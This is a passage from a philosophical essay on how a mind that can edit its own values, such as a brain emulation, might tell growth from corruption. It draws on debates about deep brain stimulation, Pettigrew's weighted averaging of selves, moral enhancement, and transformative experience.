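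Meier and D'Sa expect the confrontation to give the most detailed picture, but it is slow. Patients also often can't tell the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one coherent story. Switching the device off does not restore the earlier patient exactly, since she now remembers what she thought while it was on. The doctors would also have to switch it again so that she could respond in each state to what she said in the other. If she still disagreed with herself, there would be "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to settle the matter, because the device is always either on or off. A doctor could try to judge which answer fits her life story better, but few doctors know a patient well enough to do that.

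The authors do not recommend one strategy over the rest. They say that ranking the strategies would require adopting a particular theory of authenticity and of the self. They mainly want doctors to start asking twice.

An emulation could carry out the confrontation more cleanly than Ruth could. It could make two copies from the same saved file, edit one, and let them argue. Neither would remember having been the other, and nobody would have to wait for a current to wear off. But each copy would still judge with its own level of guilt. A referee copy set halfway between them would judge with a third level, and the assessor has no reason to think the midpoint is right.

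The last strategy looks more promising for an emulation, because an emulation could design edits more freely than doctors can design operations. The two copies of the assessor might agree on an edit that relieved her guilt about a file only once she had checked it twice. She would sleep better and still notice most of her mistakes. It would be harder to find an edit both copies could accept if they disagreed about how much benefit of the doubt a stranger deserves.

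Undoing a change also lets us ask the mind a third time, and it may then reject a change it approved both before and after. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes an imagined patient who validly consents to stimulation, embraces her new desires while it is on and asks for more. When it stops, she is horrified by how she changed and withdraws her consent. Her last answer is better informed than her first because she has now experienced both conditions. But stopping the stimulation has also brought back her old desires, including those the treatment was meant to relieve.

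### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, rather than looking for the one self with authority. The present self chooses on behalf of all of them. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short public version of the argument, he describes the present self as holding the power to decide for a while and then passing it on. On this view, combining the selves' values is like combining those of citizens who disagree.

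He does this with a weighted average. Suppose that *s* is one complete way things might go, including how the person's values develop. The value of *s* for the whole person is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

where U₁(s) is how highly the self at the first time rates *s*, U₂(s) is the rating by the self at the second time, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They may differ from one possible life to another. If the person is unsure how things will go, she multiplies the value of each possibility by its probability, given the option she is considering, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. Only the ratings need averaging across selves. For the probabilities she can use her present beliefs, because well-formed beliefs already take account of what she knows about her past and future opinions.

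The average gives the answer Pettigrew wants about the man who would approve of a bad bargain both before and after the change. If his present self has three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, and staying childless scores 120. Pettigrew would keep the double test, but he would have people answer each time with their averaged values instead of the values they hold at that time.

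Suppose an emulation is considering an edit, and its present self rates editing at 2 and staying as it is at 6. If it edits itself, its future self will rate having done so at 9. If it doesn't, its future self will still rate staying at 6. Let *w* be the weight on the present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the future self. Editing scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which is 9 − 7*w*, and staying scores 6 whatever the weights are. Editing scores higher if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so an emulation that gave its two selves equal weight would not edit itself.

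Pettigrew works through a choice of the same form. Aneri could work in conservation, which she rates at 5, or join the police, which she rates at 3. But police work would make her more conformist, and she would then rate it at 10. If she gives no weight to her past selves, she should join the police when she gives her present self less than 5/7 of the total weight.

The method has an advantage over the simpler tests because it takes account of how strongly each self cares. But Pettigrew asks only what would be good for the person who chooses, and he sets aside whether the choice is morally good. An edit could therefore score well with every version of the assessor and still be bad for the people whose claims she handles.

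### When an edit raises its own score

Suppose the emulation's edit also makes it much more enthusiastic about having been edited, so that the edited self rates the edit 100 instead of 9. Editing now scores 100 − 98*w*, which beats 6 whenever *w* is below about 0.96. The present self could hold 95 per cent of the weight and still be outvoted. If it held 99 per cent, a rating a little above 400 would be enough to outvote it. As long as the edited self has some weight, a high enough rating from it will decide the result.

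A rating of 100 means little until someone fixes a scale. Pettigrew compares ratings with temperatures, which nobody should average if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. An emulation that merely multiplied all its ratings by ten would still have the same values, expressed in different units.

One way to fix the scale is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. This would cap what an edit could gain, however enthusiastic the edited self became. If the present self rated editing at 0.2 and staying at 0.6, and the edited self gave its new condition the maximum of 1, editing would win only if *w* were below one half.

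But Pettigrew rejects this rule, using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale, which raises his rating of everything better, including a lemon ice cream, although he likes ice cream no more than before. Under such a rule, an emulation could raise its score by editing itself to imagine worse horrors.

He also rejects setting the scale by finding outcomes that the earlier and later selves value equally. An important change in values tends to alter how someone rates every complete outcome, so there may be no such outcomes.

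His own solution is to compare differences. Suppose joining the police made Aneri rate life as an officer with chocolate ice cream more highly. She might judge that this increase exactly equals how much she used to prefer that life to the same life with vanilla. Two judgements of this kind would put her old and new ratings on one scale.

On a common scale, an edit can't make the new condition rate higher just by changing the units, but it still can by making the mind care more, because then 100 is the correct rating. For Pettigrew, the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity, which shows in how disappointed people are when they miss something and what they will risk to get it. An emulation that strengthened its attachment to its new condition would be desperate to keep it and would take large risks to do so. The later self also has to compare the old and new ratings, and the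 edit may have altered its ability to compare them.

The same arithmetic produces a verdict that Pettigrew accepts. The man who didn't want a child, but would be glad to have been nudged, rates life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, his rating of parenthood will rise to 128. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, adopting scores 38 and staying childless scores 12, so Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge him to adopt. Many people would agree that a parent's love should count for a great deal, but that love enters the formula only as the rating of 128. The formula would give the same answer if an edit to the man's enthusiasm had produced that rating.

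### Who sets the weights

The present self could resist by giving the edited self less weight. Pettigrew thinks people have some obligation to give weight to each of their selves, and more to selves whom a decision will especially affect or whose past sacrifices they now benefit from. They may give less weight to selves whose values seem alien, and none to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks eating meat is wrong can ignore the self who enjoyed it.

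By this rule, an emulation that foresaw becoming cruel could deny its cruel future self a vote. But the self making the choice decides what counts as abhorrent, so the exception protects good values only in a mind that already has them. A fanatical emulation could also deny a vote to the tolerant self it might become.

Burri objects more generally that the theory hardly constrains the weights it gives to different selves. The weights must add up to 1, but beyond that Pettigrew offers only considerations that make some choices more reasonable than others. Burri would let people add that morally better selves deserve more weight. That seems right as ethics, but it doesn't help tell growth from corruption, because a mind would have to know which of its selves was morally better before it could set the weights.

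People often have not decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favoured it. Without this condition, governments could shape what their citizens care about and justify it by the citizens' later satisfaction. A company selling edits could do the same to an emulation that had never thought about those weights.

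Copying causes another difficulty. Pettigrew notes that requiring the weights to add up to 1 is harmless when every possible life contains the same number of selves, but may be implausible when the numbers differ. An emulation's edited future might contain a thousand copies and its unedited future only one. If every copy counted equally, the emulation could outweigh its present self by making more copies.

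The average can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. In one example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the description mentions only whether he adopts her, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it also covers whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and how his preferences will shift as he finds out, adopting scores 0 and not adopting comes out ahead. Pettigrew responds that the description must include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. A person might roughly manage this, but an emulation that could edit itself to care about almost anything would have no obvious point at which to stop adding detail.

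### Twenty small steps

A mind that can edit itself can do so repeatedly. Even if it approves of each change both before and after making it, it may not approve of the overall change.

Suppose the assessor's sensitivity to guilt is 100 on some scale, and she lowers it 5 points at a time. Each version of her approves of any version within 10 points of itself and rejects the rest. The version at 100 is happy to move to 95, and the version at 95 is glad she did and happy to move to 90. After twenty edits she is at 0. The versions just before and after each edit approved of it, but the original would have rejected every version from the third edit onward, because they all fall below 90.

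No single edit in this chain need involve haste, deception or bundled approval. The chain works because each version of the mind can be close enough to the next to approve of it, even if the first is too far from the last to do so, just as a series of shades that look alike in pairs can run from red to orange. People change this way too. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" some people make from the political left to the right as they age. This shift takes decades, and their friends can comment on it. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could make twenty edits, reflect for a subjective week after each, and finish in under three and a half hours.

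The assessor could prevent this by keeping a copy of her original self and asking it to approve every edit. That would stop her at 90. But it would also stop a callous emulation that was making itself kinder 5 points at a time, if its original self would accept only a little more kindness. Many adults hold values that would have appalled them at fifteen, and giving their younger selves a veto would have blocked the good changes along with the bad.

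Averaging would give the original version some weight but no veto, and that weight would shrink as the edits accumulated. When the assessor considered her twentieth edit, there would be twenty versions of her so far and one to come, so equal weighting would leave the original with less than 5 per cent. Later versions could give the original even less if they found it alien. In the calculation about Aneri's career, her past selves get no weight.

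One compromise is to require approval from the version that existed one subjective year earlier. With the same 10-point tolerance, the assessor could drift by no more than 10 points in a year. She could still go from 100 to 0 in about nine years, or a little over three days at a thousand times human speed.

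## Does it matter whether a value changed through reasons or through direct intervention?

We can look at how a change came about instead of asking whether the mind approves of it. Suppose the claims assessor, rather than editing her guilt, had gone through two hundred of her old refusals with a colleague, found that all but three were correct, and gradually stopped lying awake. Her guilt might have fallen as far as it did with the edit, but because of what she had learned. If forty of the refusals had been wrong, she would presumably have felt worse.

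A natural view is that a change in values is growth if it responds to reasons and corruption if it bypasses them. This is appealing partly because a process that responds to reasons tends to produce a change only when the reasons favour it. Reviewing the files would relieve the assessor's guilt only if the guilt was unfounded. Turning down a setting relieves it either way, so her relief is then no evidence that the guilt was unfounded.

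The philosopher Thomas Douglas similarly argues in *Protecting Minds* (2026) that people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. The clearest violations are interventions that physically change someone's brain states without consent. Douglas defends the right partly by arguing that people own themselves, and therefore their minds, so it seems to restrain other people rather than the owner. The assessor didn't violate this right by editing herself, but she might still have reason to distrust a change made through a process that doesn't respond to reasons.

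### Levy's parity principle

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, a talk defending his parity principle, the neuroethicist Neil Levy (2016) argues that a change to someone's mind should be judged morally by how it affects the person, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether the change came through reasons or direct intervention.

One argument for treating changes to a person's brain and changes to their surroundings alike is that minds depend heavily on their surroundings. In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher explains this using a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has a poor memory and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook, while Inga simply remembers. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is arguably part of his mind. Tearing out a page would then alter his mind, just as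 surgery could alter Inga's. Levy also has a weaker version, which doesn't require the notebook to be part of Otto's mind. On this version, a reason to object to altering someone's brain is an equally strong reason to object to changing their surroundings, as long as it applies in both cases. Accepting this principle could make people less worried about brain implants, or more worried about who can delete things from their phones.

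Critics reply that brains and notebooks differ in ways that matter. Unlike a note, a memory in the brain changes as its owner recalls it, and it affects how she perceives and plans. Otto can also buy a new notebook, but nobody can replace a destroyed hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form long-term memories. An emulation with a backup could replace its hippocampus, so in this respect its memories would be more like Otto's notes. But they would still be closely connected to its values, and a small edit could have wider effects than a missing page. Levy can accept all this, because he can object to an intervention's wider effects without objecting to the means.

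The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits* (2009) that new enhancement technologies pose no unique threat to autonomy. They later argued that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, and so produce states that people control less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy answers that influences a person does process psychologically can destroy control just as thoroughly, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influences threaten autonomy "far more often and far more deeply" at present, so the distinction isn't useful even as a rule of thumb.

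That last point depends on how rare direct interventions are. Advertisements reach almost everyone, while few people have electrodes in their brains. If edits became as common among emulations as advertisements are among people, a habit of distrusting direct changes might be worth having, even if Levy is right about the principle.

### How much the person takes part

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, try to explain what is worrying about direct interventions without objecting to all of them. They think the important distinction is between active interventions, which need psychological or behavioural effort from the person they change, and passive ones, which bring about the result by themselves. They see this as a matter of degree. Deep brain stimulation stops a Parkinson's patient's tremor without any effort from the patient. Cognitive behavioural therapy takes a great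 deal of effort, because patients practise new ways of thinking from day to day. Neurofeedback lies somewhere in between.

Effort matters to Focquaert and Schermer because it gives people a chance to reconsider. They describe someone in therapy for her temper who may feel she is losing a spontaneity she values. She can then leave, or keep some of the changes and resist others, much as Larry could have given up jogging. A passive change may happen all at once, and sometimes the person never notices it. Focquaert and Schermer would still allow such changes if the person consents, is told beforehand about possible personality changes, and gets help afterwards to notice and think about them.

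Bublitz doubts that effort is the right thing to look for. In a comment published with Focquaert and Schermer's reply, he imagines a state that screens a film about Yazidi refugees, which changes many viewers' opinions about immigration. The viewers hardly exert themselves, while someone who takes LSD may spend hours examining her altered perceptions and wondering about questions that now look different to her.

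Bublitz also objects to saying that some interventions target the mind and others the brain, because every change of mind is a change in the brain. He compares watching psychedelic patterns on a screen with swallowing a drug that produces similar visions. The drug has to be digested before it reaches the brain, while light from the screen triggers brain activity as soon as it reaches the eye, so the patterns seem more direct. If people want to keep the word "indirect", he suggests reserving it for influences that arrive through the senses. He thinks people have more control over these, partly because evolution shaped the nervous system to process them. Bublitz ultimately cares about control, so he thinks a patient who adjusts her own brain stimulator keeps her autonomy even though the current produces the change. Focquaert and Schermer agree with much of this, but think that abrupt or unnoticed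 changes make it harder for people to reflect.

The assessor's edit looks acceptable by Bublitz's standard, since she controlled how much it reduced her guilt. But that control doesn't help her know how much she ought to reduce it.

Focquaert and Schermer also follow the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in dividing the ability to respond to reasons into recognising reasons and acting on them. Making psychopaths more fearful might stop them from hurting people without helping them see why they shouldn't, so they call this behaviour control rather than moral enhancement. Reducing the impulsiveness of someone who already knows right from wrong could be a real enhancement, because it would help him act on reasons he recognises. If the assessor relied on guilt to notice problems, the edit weakened her ability to recognise reasons, though she might still act perfectly well on the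 few she notices.

### Sudden changes and irresistible ones

Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar at the University of Aberdeen, thinks the worry about passive interventions combines three concerns that should be kept apart: whether the change is sudden, whether the person can resist it, and whether they rationally endorse it. Her comment appears with Schermer and Focquaert's reply, also titled *Moral Enhancement* (2015).

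The speed of a change in values is a poor guide to whether it threatens autonomy. Shaw imagines a weekly injection that strengthens empathy a little each time for several months, leaving plenty of opportunities to stop. She contrasts this with a reckless driver who hears one talk by a crash victim and never drives recklessly again. The driver changed in an afternoon, but few people would worry about his autonomy.

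Being unable to reject a change at will is also not always bad. A man who has heard a convincing argument that a profitable plan is dishonest may be unable to go on believing it is honest, even if he wishes he could. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens and live. Shaw suggests that an instant cure for addiction might likewise promote an addict's autonomy better than a slow treatment he could abandon.

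She thinks rational endorsement does matter. A moral argument changes people by giving them reasons, and they can resist it if they find those reasons unpersuasive. A drug doesn't give them that chance, so whoever administers it should seek the person's consent beforehand and endorsement afterwards. But some influences that work through the mind, such as hypnosis and subliminal messages, don't give people good reasons either. Deception may also fail to give good reasons, even when it helps. For example, a weak-willed man who wrongly believes he has taken a pill for self-control may behave better because of a placebo effect.

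For a self-editing mind, Shaw's safeguard brings back the test of approval before and after, with the weaknesses already described. In their reply, Schermer and Focquaert more usefully distinguish moral beliefs, which people can change by moral reasoning, from empathy and self-control. Someone can have good moral reasons to become more empathetic but be unable to reason herself into it, and so need practice or perhaps a more passive intervention.

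### Manipulative arguments and helpful drugs

The distinction between reasons and interventions therefore isn't the same as the one between talk and technology. Danaher argues that the external technologies now in common use are more likely to bypass moral reasoning than changes inside the brain would be. An app can tell people what to do, reward them for doing it, and leave them with no idea why it was right. He mentions apps that automatically send affectionate messages to a partner. A drug that increased empathy might instead help someone notice things about the people around her and understand why those things matter. Danaher admits that his argument relies on an uncertain prediction about how the technologies will develop.

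Direct intervention can also help a mind to reason, as adjusting the stimulation did for the manic Parkinson's patient. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) describes James, a judge who knows that his racist upbringing still affects his work. He is inclined to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug would reduce this bias by acting on his emotions, without giving him any arguments. He might then give more weight to the evidence and less to the defendant's race, which would make him more responsive to reasons.

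### The freedom to fall

John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of human enhancement, thinks that changing people's moral emotions directly would take away a precious freedom. He wants people to be good but still able to choose otherwise. He takes the idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. In a passage Douglas quotes, Harris writes that "sufficiency to stand is worthless, literally morally bankrupt, without freedom to fall".

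Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, points out that Harris uses "freedom" to mean sometimes the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose to do wrong. Pugh illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions the violent Alex to feel sick whenever he is about to attack someone. Alex still decides to be violent but can't act on the decision, so he has lost freedom of action. If the treatment had changed his motives so that he never decided to attack anyone, he would have lost freedom of choice.

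On Pugh's reading, Harris cares about the two together because a choice that can't affect the world is hardly worth having, and this is why he opposes the God Machine. This imaginary computer, devised by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, monitors people's thoughts and changes their minds only when they are about to do something terrible. Persson and Savulescu say that people who never trigger the machine remain fully responsible for what they do. Harris disagrees, and Pugh suggests an Aristotelian explanation. For Aristotle, a good life consists in acting virtuously, not just in having a virtuous character. With the machine switched on, no atrocity would occur whatever people decided, so their decisions would not make the difference that such a life requires. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that the machine would leave people extensive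 freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) questions whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it prevented people from autonomously choosing to try to be good.

Pugh thinks arguments from freedom against moral enhancement face a dilemma. The freedom has to be valuable enough to outweigh the harm that enhancement would prevent. But the more valuable it is, the harder it is to excuse accepted practices that also restrict it. An American naval prison once painted its holding cells a shade called Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested the colour made people less aggressive. The paint was not a reason to be less aggressive, and nobody asked the prisoners for their consent. If a drug with the same effect would destroy the basis of moral agency, it seems the paint did too, which is hard to believe.

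Douglas adds that many direct changes don't reduce the freedom to be immoral. Installing an overwhelming desire to give to charity might reduce it, but James's drug removes an obstacle to judging fairly, and after taking it he could still hand down an unjust sentence if he wanted to. Douglas also thinks this freedom sometimes matters less than the harm it allows. Someone who sees a murder about to happen should stop it, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil.

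Pugh limits his discussion to enhancements that people undergo without free consent. An emulation that deleted its own ability to be cruel would have chosen that change, so the objection from freedom is weaker in its case. However, if it could no longer consider certain actions, it might be unable to discover that it had been wrong to rule one out.

### Credit for becoming better

Harris also worries that direct enhancement produces only superficial goodness, and Douglas responds to this in *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*. An exposition on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains the worry by distinguishing two ways of doing what morality requires. Someone who gives to charity at gunpoint conforms to morality in a brute way, because her action fits the moral reasons but she has not thought about them. Someone who reads Peter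 Singer, accepts his argument and gives the same amount conforms through deliberation.

The argument against enhancement is that actions resulting from it have less moral worth than actions resulting from deliberation. On this argument, an action has more moral worth if its psychological history deserves more praise, and deliberation deserves more praise than brute conformity, which is all that enhancement produces. Douglas considers several versions of this argument and rejects them all. In each case, he thinks either that enhanced actions can also have the proposed source of worth or that the proposed source is unconvincing.

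James's case makes the first reply plausible. The drug lessened his bias without deliberation, but he still has to weigh the evidence each time he passes sentence, and he may have excellent reasons for the sentence he chooses. The argument rests on a confusion between how he became able to judge fairly and how he reaches each judgment. It would be more convincing against a drug that made him pass lenient sentences regardless of the evidence.

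He might deserve less credit for improving than a judge who overcame the same prejudice through years of effort. But other people may care more about whether he is better than about how much credit he deserves. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024) asks how many people should die or suffer mistreatment while a woman called Alison takes her time to improve herself through effort, and suggests that the answer is plausibly none. By the same reasoning, if the assessor had edited herself to be fairer, the widow would have little cause to complain that the change had been too easy.

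### Installing conclusions or improving reasoning

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, uses "direct" in another sense. He calls an enhancement direct if it aims to give people particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer thinks correct. It is indirect if it makes people more reliable at finding out what is right, without deciding the answer for them. A school lesson can therefore be direct, and a drug can be indirect.

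Schaefer prefers indirect enhancement. It could make people better at spotting contradictions, help them understand moral concepts more clearly, or make them less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. In direct enhancement, he thinks, the enhancer has "rigged the game", so that people go through the motions of reasoning but reach the conclusion the enhancer wanted. This can happen even if the enhancement works on reasoning itself. An enhancer who wanted more altruism might strengthen whichever habits of thought made people altruistic, whether or not those habits were good.

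Douglas's main argument comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. Enhancers can be wrong about morality, and a widespread programme of direct enhancement would leave fewer dissenters who might correct them. The history Douglas recounts supports this. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped that electrical brain stimulation could create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were defending its use to quell civil rights riots, and people later used such techniques to try to "cure" homosexuality.

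Schaefer objects to large programmes but is willing to let individuals alter themselves. But a single emulation could amount to a large programme. If the assessor copied herself a thousand times after the edit, the copies could replace a whole claims department, and probably none of them would lie awake over the widow.

Schaefer also recommends reducing weakness of will, the failure to do what one thinks best. Huckleberry Finn is an obvious problem for this proposal. He sincerely believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Schaefer replies that weakness of will seldom leads people to do the right thing, and that people usually take more into account when they form a considered judgement than when they act on impulse against it. That may be true for most people, but an emulation might remove its weakness of will entirely, and if Huck had done that,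 he would have betrayed Jim. So even a mind that only wants to be good has reason to keep some freedom to act against its principles, because they may be mistaken.

Better reasoning may not be enough either. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, propose improving the processes that make people such as judges, jurors and officials more reliable in their moral judgements. But the assessor could reason perfectly from the premise that strangers deserve no benefit of the doubt. Schaefer accepts that basic intuitions may not be open to logical analysis. People may also disagree about what counts as a bias. A colleague who wanted the files cleared might have called the assessor's guilt a bias and offered to correct it.

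### Influences that work whatever their content

Some philosophers suggest that an influence, whatever its means, is suspect if it would have worked with any content. Suppose an orator can convince his audience of anything, or a pattern of flashing pixels can make people believe whatever the designer chooses. Someone convinced in either way has learned little about whether the belief is true, because she would have been just as convinced of the opposite.

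A tool that could set any of an emulation's values to any level would fail this test badly. The assessor could have used it just as easily to double her guilt or to give herself a passion for stamp collecting.

But love of one's home town fails the test too. Someone who grew up in Leeds and loves it would probably have loved Hull if her parents had moved there. Attachment to family is similar, yet hardly anyone thinks these loves are corrupt. One explanation is that she isn't claiming Leeds is better than Hull. The test is reasonable for a belief that is supposed to reflect how good something is, but an attachment to a place may not need that basis. This limits the test a good deal, since many of the things people value most are attachments.

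An influence that seems dangerous can also pass the test. Imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether to read it. The novel works because of its content, since a cookery book would have no such effect. She now regards the conversion as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think the novel had opened her eyes. She can predict this change, but she can't work out from it which view is right.

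The verdict also depends on how broadly we describe the influence. This novel could not have made its readers more generous, but perhaps its author could have written another, with the same charm and sympathetic narrator, that did. If so, the author's method can persuade readers of either conclusion. An argument for egoism would be less suspicious if a reader could restate it in plain prose, without the charm, and still find it convincing.

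### Learning and editing in the same file

Reasons and interventions are even harder to separate in an emulation. When an emulation reads a book, its simulated eyes send signals to simulated neurons, and the connections between those neurons change slightly. This changes some of the numbers stored in the emulation's file, as a direct edit would. Someone who saw only the file before and after might be unable to tell whether the emulation had read a moving account of poverty or edited itself.

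Reading a book and being edited directly differ in what determines an emulation's new numbers. What an emulation learns from a book depends on what it already believes and cares about, so a pamphlet may persuade one reader and annoy another. An editor can write the same conclusion into both. This difference fits the view that corruption bypasses reasons, and it doesn't require a distinction between mind and brain.

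However, a direct intervention can closely match a change made through reasons. Suppose a copy of the assessor spends a subjective year reviewing old files and arguing with colleagues, and her guilt gradually falls from 100 to 60. An engineer records every difference between her file at the start of the year and at the end, then applies those differences to the original assessor, who has been paused. The two files are now identical. The original will remember a year of arguments that she never had, but every later conversation will go exactly as it would have gone with the copy.

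If the copy grew, it would be strange to say that the original is now corrupt, because they have the same values and the same ability to question them. The engineer's edit bypassed the original's reasoning, but it reproduced the result of reasoning that would have persuaded her. A log of the copy's year would let others check this. The case would be different if the engineer had pasted the same new level of guilt into a colleague who would have found the arguments weak, or if he had run a hundred copies and chosen the one whose year of reflection happened to suit the company.

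### Reasons for the edit and reasons for the value

A person can have good reasons to edit a value that are not reasons to hold the new one. The assessor wanted to work faster, sleep better and keep her job. These may have been sensible reasons for reducing her guilt, but they have no bearing on how much benefit of the doubt a stranger deserves. A bonus from her employer for caring less about claimants would also have been a reason to make the edit, but it would not have shown that claimants matter less.

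In another of Douglas's examples, the two kinds of reasons match. A man believes he ought to care more about the global poor, but has trouble feeling much sympathy for them. He sets his television to flash images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. The images give him no reasons he could consider. But he arranged them because he thought the poor deserved more sympathy, and that is also a reason for the sympathy he now feels.

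This preserves much of the view that growth is a response to reasons. A change can count as growth even if the intervention that caused it bypassed the mind's reasoning, as long as the mind chose the intervention for reasons that support the result. By this standard, the judge's drug looks much better than the assessor's edit, though both act directly on emotions.

A matching reason can still be terrible. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews and the suppression of sympathy for them. If Himmler could have edited out his remaining sympathy, his reason for the edit would also, in his view, have supported the result. Requiring a matching reason also assumes that a mind can appreciate the reasons for a value it doesn't yet have, which may often be impossible.

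So it also makes sense to ask whether good arguments could still change the new value. Himmler's edit would have been especially dangerous because sympathy might have helped show him he was wrong. The assessor could test her own edit by having someone audit her refusals. If the audit showed that forty of them were unfair and this troubled her enough to reopen the files, she could still correct herself. If she accepted the figures and went back to work untroubled, that would be evidence that she had lost something she needed. An emulation could also show the same audit to an unedited copy and compare the copy's reaction with its own.

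This question works better than the test of content in the two awkward cases. A woman who loves Leeds only because she grew up there can still learn something shameful about the city and love it less. A reader who became an egoist because of the novel is in less danger if a friend's illness could change her mind again than if she now dismisses every appeal to other people's needs as naive.

But good values should not yield to every objection. A parent who could be talked out of loving her child would not be wiser for it, and a humane emulation might listen carefully to a case for cruelty and remain unmoved. The test is whether the mind can still understand an objection and change if the objection is good. The assessor and her unedited copy may also disagree about which objections are good. The copy might think the widow's distress was a reason to look at the claim again, while the assessor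 thought it was irrelevant.

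## Can a mind have good reason to adopt a value it does not yet hold?

Suppose an emulation has never cared for music. It suspects from the way other people talk that it is missing something, and it considers editing itself to love music. The reasons it can appreciate now come from things it already cares about, such as having something to do with friends, and they are reasons to find music useful. A music lover would give reasons to do with the music itself, but those mean little to the emulation yet.

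Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. If a person's new value follows from the values she has, she is only working out the consequences of who she already was. If it doesn't follow from them, it came to her by accident or from outside, and she didn't create it.

Suppose someone discovers that a value she holds requires her to value something she hates. She could embrace the hated thing or give up the original value. If she embraces it because she cared more about the original value, her old values determined her choice. If nothing in her old values determined it, she chose on a whim. Asking where the old values came from only raises the same dilemma about an earlier self. An emulation that allowed itself only the edits its present values supported could therefore become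 more consistent, but it could never come to care about anything really new.

### Dracula's offer

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula coming at midnight and offering to turn someone into a vampire. She has a few moments to decide and will never get another chance. She has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who say the choice is easy. A friend who is already a vampire tells her that only a vampire can understand the value of being one, but he knows her well and is sure she will be happy.

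Becoming a vampire is a transformative experience in Paul's strict sense because it would teach a person what being a vampire is like and, through that experience, permanently change what she cares about. She could not learn what it is like from a description, just as someone who has never seen colour could not learn from a description what blue looks like. Paul thinks that having a first child, emigrating or joining the military can change a person in both ways too.

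Ordinary decision theory, like Pettigrew's method, weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet with an even chance of winning $105. Its expected value is (0.5 × 105) + (0.5 × −100), or $2.50, so it is worth taking. The person facing Dracula can't do this calculation, because the value of a vampire's life depends largely on what it is like, which she can't know beforehand. A more cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, wouldn't help, since she would still have to know how bad the outcomes were. Even if she knew that, she would have to decide whether to use her present preferences or the vampire's. And if the vampire seemed alien enough, she might not regard its happiness as hers.

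Some philosophers reply that she needs less information than Paul supposes. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems reasonable to look. Pettigrew would similarly use evidence about how other people's preferences changed, along with his weighted average of selves. Bloom's *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019) stages a debate about how far such evidence should guide anyone, and compares becoming a vampire with having a child and eating durian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that someone who relies only on reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the life would be like for her. Paul thinks an authentic choice requires her to assign the values herself.

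Paul mentions in passing another weakness of the reports, which is that the bite may twist vampires' desires. If it does, more reports from contented vampires would not make the evidence any stronger.

Paul's transformative choices are irreversible, whereas an emulation could save a copy of itself, live as a vampire for a week and then restore the copy. But the restored copy would know no more than it did before, because everything it had learned was in the version it discarded. It could read the vampire's diary, but that would only give it another report of what being a vampire is like. If it instead kept the memories and restored only its old values, it might remember the nights as an adult remembers a childhood game that now bores him. He knows he loved the game, but he can't tell from memory whether he has outgrown it or lost the ability to enjoy it.

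Paul's preferred solution is to choose the new life to discover what it is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant (*Transformative Experience*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). She also suggests that a person might simply want new preferences. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) objects that this would be as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. If an emulation had tried neither kindness nor callousness, relying on this reason would give it as much reason to install one as the other.

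### Aspiration

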